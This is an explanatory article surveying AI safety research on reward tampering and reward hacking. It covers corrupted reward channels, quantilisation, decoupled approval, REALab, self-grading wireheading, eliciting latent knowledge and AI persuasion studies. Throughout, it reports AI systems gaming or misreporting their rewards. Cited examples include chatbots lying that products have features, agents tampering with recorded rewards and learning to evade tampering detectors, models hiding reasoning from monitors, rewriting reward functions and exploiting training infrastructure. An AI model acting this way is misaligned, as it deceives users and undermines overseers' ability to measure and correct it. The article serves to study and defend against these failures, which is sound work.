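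Half of the participants used a chatbot that the researchers had trained on immediate ratings. On average, they gave it 3.74 out of 5 before learning the outcome and 2.65 afterwards. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done. In simulations, chatbots trained this way sometimes claimed that a product had a required feature when it didn't.

The other participants used a chatbot trained with the researchers' alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a language model then simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the right resolution. An evaluator judges the conversation only after this simulation, and the chatbot is trained on that judgement.

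| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit is 0 if someone buys nothing and −1 if they buy a product that doesn't meet their requirement. If the product is suitable, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. Someone who spends $1,800 on a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $900 scores 0.5.

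The participants in this study were real people, but a language model produced the ratings used for training. In the shopping conversations, participants chose from a few set questions and read prepared replies. They did better with the second chatbot in this shop, but the study doesn't show how well the method would work with real users' ratings or open-ended conversations.

### Why the simulator matters

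Hindsight feedback changes whose expectations affect the rating. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that the cheapest one does, and the shopper becomes 95% sure of it, she expects a benefit of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 from buying it. If the chatbot tells the truth, she buys nothing and gets 0, so an immediate rating based on her expectations will favour the lie.

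An accurate simulator reveals that the television she bought isn't 8K, which makes its benefit −1, so the truthful answer now gets the better rating. The chatbot can still influence what she buys, but making a bad purchase sound good doesn't improve its rating.

If the simulator is wrong, the chatbot can benefit from its mistakes instead. Let *q* be the probability that the simulator gives to the television having 8K resolution. The average simulated benefit of buying it is then

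*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1

With *q* = 0.6, the average is 0.2, so a lie that leads to a purchase does better than the truth. A chatbot trained for long enough might learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors are less dangerous than the user's because the chatbot can't influence them. This is true only if the simulator works out the facts without seeing the conversation. Otherwise, it may accept the chatbot's claim about the television. Even if the chatbot can't influence the simulator's errors, it could still learn to exploit them.

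In simulations with Llama 2, training on immediate ratings led to an average benefit of −0.71. Hindsight training raised this to 0.18 with a large model as the simulator and to 0.12 with a weaker one, the small model that the chatbot itself was based on. Hindsight training can therefore help a lot even with an imperfect simulator, at least when the question is whether a product has a listed feature, but it is much harder to simulate what will happen if someone leaves their partner.

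The researchers also prove a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only the first *N* steps of what happens. If *D* is the difference between the best and worst possible reward at each step, and *γ* is the discount factor for later rewards, the resulting error in comparing two conversations is at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × *D* / (1 − *γ*)

With *D* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The limit covers only consequences that come too late for the evaluator to see, so it doesn't protect against a simulator that shows the wrong consequences.

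### What later ratings can and can't add

Developers could avoid the simulator by waiting and asking real users again. They would get far fewer ratings, but they might not need many. Given how much individual ratings varied in the shopping study, about 13 later ratings per chatbot would typically be enough to separate the later averages by two standard errors. The immediate averages differed by only 0.05, in favour of the worse chatbot, so developers couldn't use them to tell which chatbot gave better advice, even with a million more immediate ratings.

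Outside an experiment, later ratings are harder to interpret. Many users won't reply, and the ones who do may be unusually pleased or angry. A holiday can go badly because of the weather, even if the chatbot's advice was good. The effects of career or medical advice may take years to appear, and by then the developer will have replaced the model.

Waiting also helps only if people find out they were wrong. A shopper will discover that her television isn't 8K, but someone who wrongly believes there is a conspiracy against them may never find out. In Sharma and colleagues' study, most users who acted on false beliefs showed no regret, and they might well have given Claude another thumbs-up a month later.

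Immediate ratings are more useful for things people can judge on the spot, such as whether an answer is clear or too long. They can also help developers find problems without serving as a reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it is a good reason for someone to read the conversation and find out what.

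## Agents that can corrupt their own reward signal

A chatbot that learns from ratings can raise its score by changing what users think. An AI system with access to the mechanism that records its score can also change the record, as in the warehouse example. Both are forms of channel hacking, which means raising the recorded signal by interfering with how reports are produced, sent or stored.

### True reward and observed reward

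In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem by adding one ingredient to the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, called a Markov decision process, an agent takes actions that move it between states, and each state gives it a reward. Everitt and colleagues give each state two rewards, both between 0 and 1. The true reward, *R*(*s*), is how good state *s* is for the designers' purpose. The observed reward, *R̂*(*s*), is the number that reaches the agent:

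*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*))

*C* is the corruption function, and its subscript means that it can differ from state to state. The paper's example is a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged in the kitchen.

The model also covers failures that involve no tampering. In an earlier experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles, hitting the same targets and losing every race. It received a high observed reward even though its true reward was zero.

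Unlike noise, corruption of this kind doesn't average out. A thousand readings in the shower will all be 1.

Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew all the facts from the start. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest possible regret across all the situations it might be in.

### Why the general problem has no solution

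Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true rewards and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem.

For example, the robot observes a reward of 1 when it is in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes cakes, but one of these two readings is false.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward if the shower reading is false | True reward if the baking reading is false |
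|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot sees the same numbers in both cases, so it has to behave the same way. If it always bakes or always showers, and the reading for that activity is false, it loses 0.8 per step compared with the other activity. The best it can do is split its time equally, which loses 0.4 in either case. The proof constructs a similar counterpart for any environment by replacing each true reward *r* with 1 − *r* and adjusting the corruption so that the agent observes the same rewards.

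The theorem depends on allowing every kind of corruption, which leaves no connection between the agent's observations and the truth. Developers therefore have to assume something about the corruption, and it is useful to know how much they need to assume.

### Why uncertainty doesn't help by itself

The agent could treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward rather than as the goal. It starts with beliefs about which rewards and corruptions are likely, updates them as it explores, and then maximises the expected true reward. If it concludes that the shower has broken its sensor, it has no reason to return.

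Everitt and colleagues show that this agent can still do as badly as one that simply maximises observed reward. This holds even when only a limited number of states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are common, with at least half of the states that might be corrupt having a true reward of 0.5 or more. With 10 states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.9 per step, the most any agent can lose in the environment they construct.

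Suppose the agent distrusts perfect scores and decides that a state showing a reward of 0.9 is its best bet. Once it has looked everywhere, it goes to that state and stays. But its readings are also compatible with the 0.9 being false, and nothing it sees there will ever contradict that number, so it can remain unsure forever.

This result is about the worst case. An agent that starts with accurate beliefs about corruption will do as well on average as its information allows. But the developer has to supply those beliefs, and the rewards alone can't correct them. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue that developers have to supply assumptions about human rationality.

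### Learning about the shower from the kitchen

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor is broken. If it could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful, the faulty sensor wouldn't affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback, because the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another.

They prove that the agent can identify every true reward if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

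- The agent can get feedback about the state from somewhere that the designers have secured, such as the laboratory.
- It can get feedback about the state from more than 2*q* places, where *q* is the largest number of places that could be corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. If at most two places are corrupt, the agent needs reports from five, because at least three will then be correct and agree with each other. Uncertainty is now useful because the agent has evidence that can resolve it, and the agent that maximises expected true reward eventually loses almost no reward per step.

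| Source of feedback | Where the agent can get it | Can it cross-check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only in the state that the reward is about | No |
| Watching a person who knows the true reward | Mostly in nearby states | Sometimes |
| Stories about what people value | Wherever it can receive them | Probably |
| Careful evaluations by a person | In the laboratory, among other places | Probably |

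The guarantee puts only a loose limit on how long the agent takes. In the proof, the agent acts at random until it has collected every report it needs. With 10 states, 4 actions and an average of up to 5 steps between states by the best route, the proof's limit on the expected time is about 21 billion steps. A sensible agent would need far fewer, but the theorem gives no tighter limit for one.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. That is reasonable for a broken sensor, but someone who wrongly believes that showering is good for the robot will say so wherever the robot is. Like peer prediction, cross-checking therefore can't correct a false belief that all the sources share. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what happens if the agent can change the corruption function, or if it gets false information about which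 state it is in.

### Choosing at random among good options

When the agent has no other source of feedback, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the one that looks best.

Suppose there are 1,000 states. Ten are corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Another 200 have an observed and true reward of 0.9, and the remaining 790 have an observed and true reward of 0.1. An agent that maximises observed reward will go to a corrupt state and get a true reward of 0. A quantiliser that picks at random from the 210 states with an observed reward of at least 0.9 has a 10/210 (4.8%) chance of choosing a corrupt one. Its average true reward is 200 × 0.9 / 210, or about 0.86.

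The advantage shrinks as corrupt states become more common:

| Corrupt states | Good states | Chance of choosing a corrupt state | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 4.8% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 200 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 200 | 200 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 600 | 200 | 75% | 0.23 |

The quantiliser's results also depend on the cut-off. With 10 corrupt states and a cut-off of 0.95, it chooses only among the corrupt states and always gets 0. With no cut-off, it chooses from all 1,000 states and averages 0.26.

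Everitt and colleagues give a formula for the cut-off. If at most a fraction *f* of the states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, a cut-off of 1 − √*f* guarantees an average true reward of at least

(1 − √*f*)²

With 1% of states corrupt, the cut-off is 0.9 and the guarantee is 0.81. The quantiliser in the example does slightly better because it has more good states to choose from than the guarantee requires.

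They also tested the method on a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps.

| Goal tiles | Ordinary learner (Q-learning) | Quantiliser, cut-off 0.2 | Quantiliser, cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
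| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The formula gives a cut-off of 0.8 for this grid. With only one goal tile, using that cut-off worked barely better than ordinary learning, probably because high rewards were too rare for the guarantee to apply.

Individual results vary widely around these averages, because this simple kind of quantiliser picks one state and stays there. In the 1,000-state example, about 20 agents in 21 get 0.9 forever and the other gets nothing. That may be acceptable if the failure is a robot that stays in the shower, but not if the corrupt state involves disabling the people who supervise it.

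*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten one. You will probably pick a good apple even if you can't vouch for any particular one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution comes from. Giving every state equal probability may not produce one. If the designers describe the shower as 500 slightly different positions and the kitchen as one, a uniform draw will usually pick the shower.

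Quantilisation also gives up the best honest options. If one of the 1,000 states really were worth 1, the quantiliser would almost never choose it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that this kind of restraint will reduce performance too much to be worth using as a safeguard. The loss may be smaller where each decision matters less, for example if a system chooses at random among several good questions to ask a person.

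### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues turned decoupled feedback into a practical training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. Since the judgement already includes those consequences, the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, and it gains nothing from an action whose only benefit is a chance to tamper later.

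The agent can still gain from tampering now. Suppose it can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which she rates 0. Tampering also adds 10 to whatever rating the system records at that step. If the agent always asks the supervisor to rate the action it takes, the system records 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks about the other, and training uses the answer only to adjust how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about. If the agent currently works half the time and tampers half the time, the recorded ratings are:

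| Action it asks about | Recorded if it works | Recorded if it tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so working keeps its lead of 1 and training makes it more likely.

The proof for one version of the method, decoupled approval policy gradients, follows the same reasoning. After each answer, the algorithm changes the policy in proportion to

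(*δ* + *c*) × ∇ log *π*(*k*)

Here *δ* is the real approval, *c* is what tampering adds, *k* is the action the agent asked about, and ∇ log *π*(*k*) is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely. These directions average to zero over the agent's questions, because making one action more likely makes others less likely. The agent chooses its question independently of what it does, so *c* does not depend on *k*, and the effect of tampering also averages to zero. Individual updates may be noisier, but on average they are the same as they would be without tampering.

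### Tests with movable rewards

In most simulations, the agent can't touch its reward signal, so researchers can't observe whether it would tamper. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) avoids this limitation with a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in the positions of ordinary objects, such as the distance between two blocks. An agent that moves a block changes the number it learns from. The blocks can also represent a person, in which case moving one corresponds to changing her reports or preferences.

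Uesato and colleagues trained agents to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded value was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
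| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval results are for policy gradients. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% was probably accidental.

Replacing long-term rewards with approval produced most of the improvement, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. An approval agent without decoupling collected apples normally until its route took it close to a block, and then it tampered. So decoupling matters most when an agent encounters opportunities to tamper on the way to its goal, as an assistant does when it has to talk to its supervisor to do its job.

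The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But when the researchers used it to penalize tampering during training, the agent learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

### What decoupled approval leaves open

The proof assumes that tampering changes the answers to all questions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real situations. Suppose the true ratings are 1 for working and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. An agent that tampers half the time will record an average of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so it will learn to tamper more. If it tampers only 5% of the time, the average for tampering is 0.5, which is still below the average for working. The method may therefore resist such corruption if tampering starts out rare.

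The same distinction applies to people. If an assistant puts its user in a good mood, she may approve of everything more by the same amount, which gives the assistant no advantage. But if it persuades her that one particular action is wise, only her approval of that action rises, and decoupling won't necessarily remove the incentive to persuade her.

The supervisor's approval also has to be accurate. In the experiments, it came from a neural network that had learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to imagine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and any mistaken beliefs about this would affect her answers. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling can make approval harder to give. Decoupling also doesn't make tampering impossible or teach the agent to avoid it, and the theory doesn't show how an agent will behave in situations unlike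 those in training.

More recent work has applied part of the idea to language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used short-sighted training with approval to avoid multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend.

### Models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly have language models grade their own answers, which can give a model direct control of its training signal. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when the grade a model gives itself is also its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

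Researchers trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a third, it received the external reward and gave no grades.

When Llama's self-assigned grades determined its reward on the summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when training ignored the grade, so much of the gap existed without any incentive to inflate grades.

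Part of that 0.55 gap may come from the accuracy measure rather than overconfidence. The researchers scored summaries by how closely their wording matched a reference summary, so a good summary in different words could score badly. Both conditions used the same measure, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The gap was also much smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong, at about 0.20 for film reviews when the grade was the reward. Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and exploit its reward at the same time.

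We should expect this result, given the incentives. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the best grade to give it under the Brier score is 0.2, but when the reward equals the grade, the best grade for every answer is 1. Quantilisation wouldn't help, because any answer can come with a perfect grade, so grades no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

Africa and Ting recommend separating the grade from the reward, but they warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands how people will use its grades. Such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it. Their study used small models and an obvious form of manipulation, so it can't show how likely such inflation is.

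Having another model do the grading doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes experiments in which one model repeatedly revised its work in response to another's scores, and the scores could keep rising while the quality of the work fell.

### Evidence from larger models

Language models seem to have rarely tampered directly with their rewards in controlled tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time in new environments, but further training against gaming and harmful behaviour didn't eliminate it. The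 review cautions that such a sequence of tasks may not arise naturally.

Other forms of reward hacking are much more common. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the research institute MIRI, reports that models increasingly cheat on tests and do so in more sophisticated ways. Two of the studies it cites found that more capable models generally cheat more often, each with an exception for one company's models, while another found the opposite. The survey also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the o3 model conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader would reward.

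Most of these cases involve exploiting a flawed test rather than altering a recorded score. Both count as corruption in Everitt and colleagues' model. A better test may fix the first problem, but the second requires keeping the record out of the agent's reach, which can be difficult in practice. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training. The company removed their access and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to use the system.

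Rogero finds general agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but finds no remedy that holds up as models become more capable. Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps detect cheating. But when developers also use the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating, much as the REALab agent learned to get past its detector. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, so that the system isn't trained against it. If developers keep changing the training until the system passes, however, they may select for tampering that the detector misses.

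## Machines trained to predict what a person will believe

An AI system that tampers with a sensor may contain information about the tampering that no person has, because its plan depended on that information. Developers could try to extract the information by training the system to answer questions. But if they train it on people's answers, it may learn to say what people would say, and people fooled by the tampering would say that nothing is wrong.

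*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a failure to avoid, in which a machine predicts human answers based on what someone would believe after watching a video. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes deliberately training a machine to predict what someone would believe after reading every relevant argument. Hubinger's proposal therefore depends on whether argument brings people's beliefs closer to the truth.

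### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system controls the vault's equipment, and some of its plans are too complicated for people to follow. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best.

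A plan that loses the diamond can score well on this measure if the camera still shows a diamond. The person judging the video sees only what the camera shows, so she doesn't know that the diamond is gone. Extra cameras help only until the system finds a plan that makes all of them show a diamond.

To predict that a vault's camera will still show a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train the reporter on cases where people are confident of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly where people can't tell.

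Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and gives that as its answer.

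| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| Theft behind a badly taped photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| Theft behind a perfect fake image | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can correctly label every case except the perfect fake, so developers can't give that case a reliable label in the training data. In all the other cases, both reporters match the labels and get the same penalty, so the data don't favour the honest one.

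Mistaken labels make the problem worse because they favor the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 videos and miss a subtle theft in 20 of them. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and disagrees with none. A developer who kept the reporter with fewer apparent errors would discard the direct translator, even though it was right about every video.

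### Labels from someone who knows the trick

One proposed fix is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9. A viewer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds none, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the viewer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right, so training favours the translator.

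Christiano and colleagues answer this with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. It detects number 9 and matches every label the operator can give, but it still uses only ideas that people have. If the AI system later exploits a fact about transistors that nobody knows, this reporter will find none of the 100 weaknesses and report that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator would report the theft.

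Developers might try to close that gap by giving people AI assistants that teach them new things about the world. Christiano and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that methods such as debate can produce assistants that honestly explain everything they find. But they object that explaining may take far more resources than predicting. For instance, a future model that predicts how proteins fold might be much cheaper to train than one that can explain why they fold that way. If so, a developer with a limited budget will have a predictor that uses facts no assistant has explained, and a reporter that imitates the best-informed person will miss any tampering that relies on those facts.

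These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, but they don't show how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their counterexamples also use a simplified predictor, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They argue that a messier, more realistic predictor would probably make honest reporting harder. However, real training might favour the direct translator for reasons the simplified cases leave out.

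In 2021, they hoped for significant progress within a year. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) still set out to explain how people could safely use predictive models without a solution.

### A market in future opinions

Hubinger's market making uses two models and a person. In its simplest form, it deals with a yes-or-no question:

1. The market maker predicts the probability of "yes" that the person will give at the end.
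2. The trader writes an argument intended to change that prediction as much as possible.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction settles.
4. The person reads the exchange and states a probability.
5. Training adjusts the market maker to predict the person's answer better, and the trader to move the predictions more.

If *f* is the person's final probability and *pₜ* is the market maker's prediction at step *t*, the market maker's penalty for that step is the cross-entropy

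−*f* log *pₜ* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *pₜ*)

and the trader's reward is the size of the next change, |*pₜ₊₁* − *pₜ*|.

Suppose the question is whether a bridge needs replacing. The market maker first predicts 0.50. The trader points out that a survey found cracks, and the prediction rises to 0.80. The trader then explains that the cracks are only in the road surface, and the prediction falls to 0.35. The trader adds that inspectors haven't examined some of the supports, and the prediction rises to 0.40. The person reads all three arguments and answers 0.40.

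| Market maker's prediction | Its penalty | Next argument | Trader's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | The bridge has cracks | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 1.05 | They are only in the road surface | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 0.68 | Some supports are unexamined | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | None | – |

The market maker gets its largest penalty for predicting 0.80, which took the cracks into account but not the reply that would follow. With enough training on questions like this, it should learn to account for the reply and keep its predictions close to 0.40 throughout. The trader will then get very little reward for mentioning the cracks alone. After training, developers discard the trader and keep the market maker, which should predict the person's eventual answer without an exchange.

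A prediction is therefore stable in Hubinger's sense only if no further argument that the trader could produce, on either side, would change it much. The small move from 0.35 to 0.40 doesn't establish this, because the trader may just have run out of good ideas.

Both models also have to be myopic, meaning that each considers only the current step. If the trader in the example gave the first two facts together, it would move the prediction from 0.50 to 0.35 and earn 0.15. It earned 0.75 by giving them separately. A trader that planned ahead could hold back information to cause as many swings as possible.

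A market maker that planned ahead could reduce its own penalty by making the person more certain, if its output could influence her. Even a perfect prediction carries a penalty of 0.67 if she ends with a probability of 0.40, but only 0.20 if she ends with 0.05. This is much like the assistant that talked the warehouse manager into saying 1.0 every morning. Hubinger proposes checking both models for signs of planning ahead, though he says it is unknown whether the checks would work.

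### Settled opinions that are wrong

Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true argument does, even after they have heard every reply, so a settled opinion can still be false. His main safeguard is cross-examination, in which the trader can question a saved copy of the model that wrote an earlier argument. If the trader exposes a lie, the prediction should move back, which rewards the trader. This works only if the person recognises the exposure as better than the lie.

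Readers of the proposal pointed out other ways for a prediction to settle on the wrong value. For example, the trader's first argument might persuade the person to adopt an extreme view and stop reading. Nothing written after that could change her answer, so the prediction would be stable.

In another reader's example, someone estimates how many coins in a large collection show heads, but can check only one coin per argument. She counts the heads she has seen and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads. With 1,000 coins and ten arguments, her estimate will end up within 5 of 500. Each new coin moves it by only 0.5, so it will look settled, but if 700 coins show heads, it will be about 200 too low.

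In a debate, by contrast, one side could claim that the first 500 coins include 350 heads, and the other could respond by naming the half of those 500 where the claim is wrong. Each round would halve the number of coins in dispute, so about ten rounds would leave a single coin that the person could check. Hubinger replies that the trader could get a similar benefit by citing the market maker's predictions about smaller groups of coins. But the person would then have to trust predictions she can't verify, and two false predictions might support each other.

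The prediction may also never settle. Whenever the market maker gets close to the person's final view, the trader has a reason to look for a new kind of argument that makes the prediction wrong.

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version of market making with language models. Copies of the same model played the market maker and the trader for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other. In the bridge example, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.40 are too far apart, so the exchange would continue. A next prediction of 0.55 would end it, even though the answer had just switched from "no" to "yes".

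Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, and compared each model's final answers with its first ones. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and fell in 22. On questions about common misconceptions, the average gain was 2.7 percentage points for the GPT models, 5.0 for the Llama models and 6.1 for the Qwen models. Some of the gain may come from having another chance to reason, since the comparison was with a single first attempt. No person took part, and the market maker gave its own opinion instead of predicting someone else's, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people would end up closer to the truth.

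### What changes people's minds

Experiments on AI persuasion give a better idea of what a trader might learn to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models that argued for positions the researchers had assigned. Participants rated their agreement before and after. Political opinions aren't simply true or false, so the change in agreement measures persuasion rather than progress towards the truth. But the researchers also used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

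One of their methods closely resembles the trader in market making. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. With two open Llama models, this made conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

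Simply telling the models to use facts and evidence had about as large an effect on persuasion. Conversations were 2.3 points (27%) more persuasive with this instruction than with a basic instruction to persuade. But only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

Models persuaded people through the number of claims they made, and the false claims don't seem to have been the reason. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its inaccurate claims increased by 2.5 points, but it didn't become significantly more persuasive. Models that tried to supply more claims tended to get more of them wrong, but these errors did little to reduce their persuasiveness.

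In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled people who could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat on a non-political topic.

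| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they could write. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to a similar length and speed, the systems made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

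Participants were very poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This is a problem for Hubinger's safeguard, because a trader could rebut a true argument with false claims as easily as it could expose a lie.

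The timing of the final answer also matters. When participants rated the same issues again, usually about ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A market maker that learned from answers people gave straight after reading would be predicting opinions that largely fade. Waiting would give it more lasting opinions to predict, but by then people would have heard other arguments and forgotten many of the ones it was meant to learn from.

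### Hearing both sides

People in these persuasion experiments heard only one side, whereas the trader in market making can argue for one answer and then the other. Debate experiments are closer to market making. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

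Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. For each claim about the disease, participants judged whether it was true, questioned one or two AI advisers over three rounds, and judged it again. The correct answers came from scientific papers.

With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The overall figure hides large movements in both directions:

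| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | True | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | False | 90 | 18.9% |
| Correct | True | 135 | 89.6% |
| Correct | False | 140 | 49.3% |

Advisers who argued for the truth persuaded about three quarters of the judges who initially disagreed with them, while advisers who argued for a falsehood persuaded about half. But more judges started out right than wrong, so judges changed slightly more answers from right to wrong (85) than from wrong to right (79).

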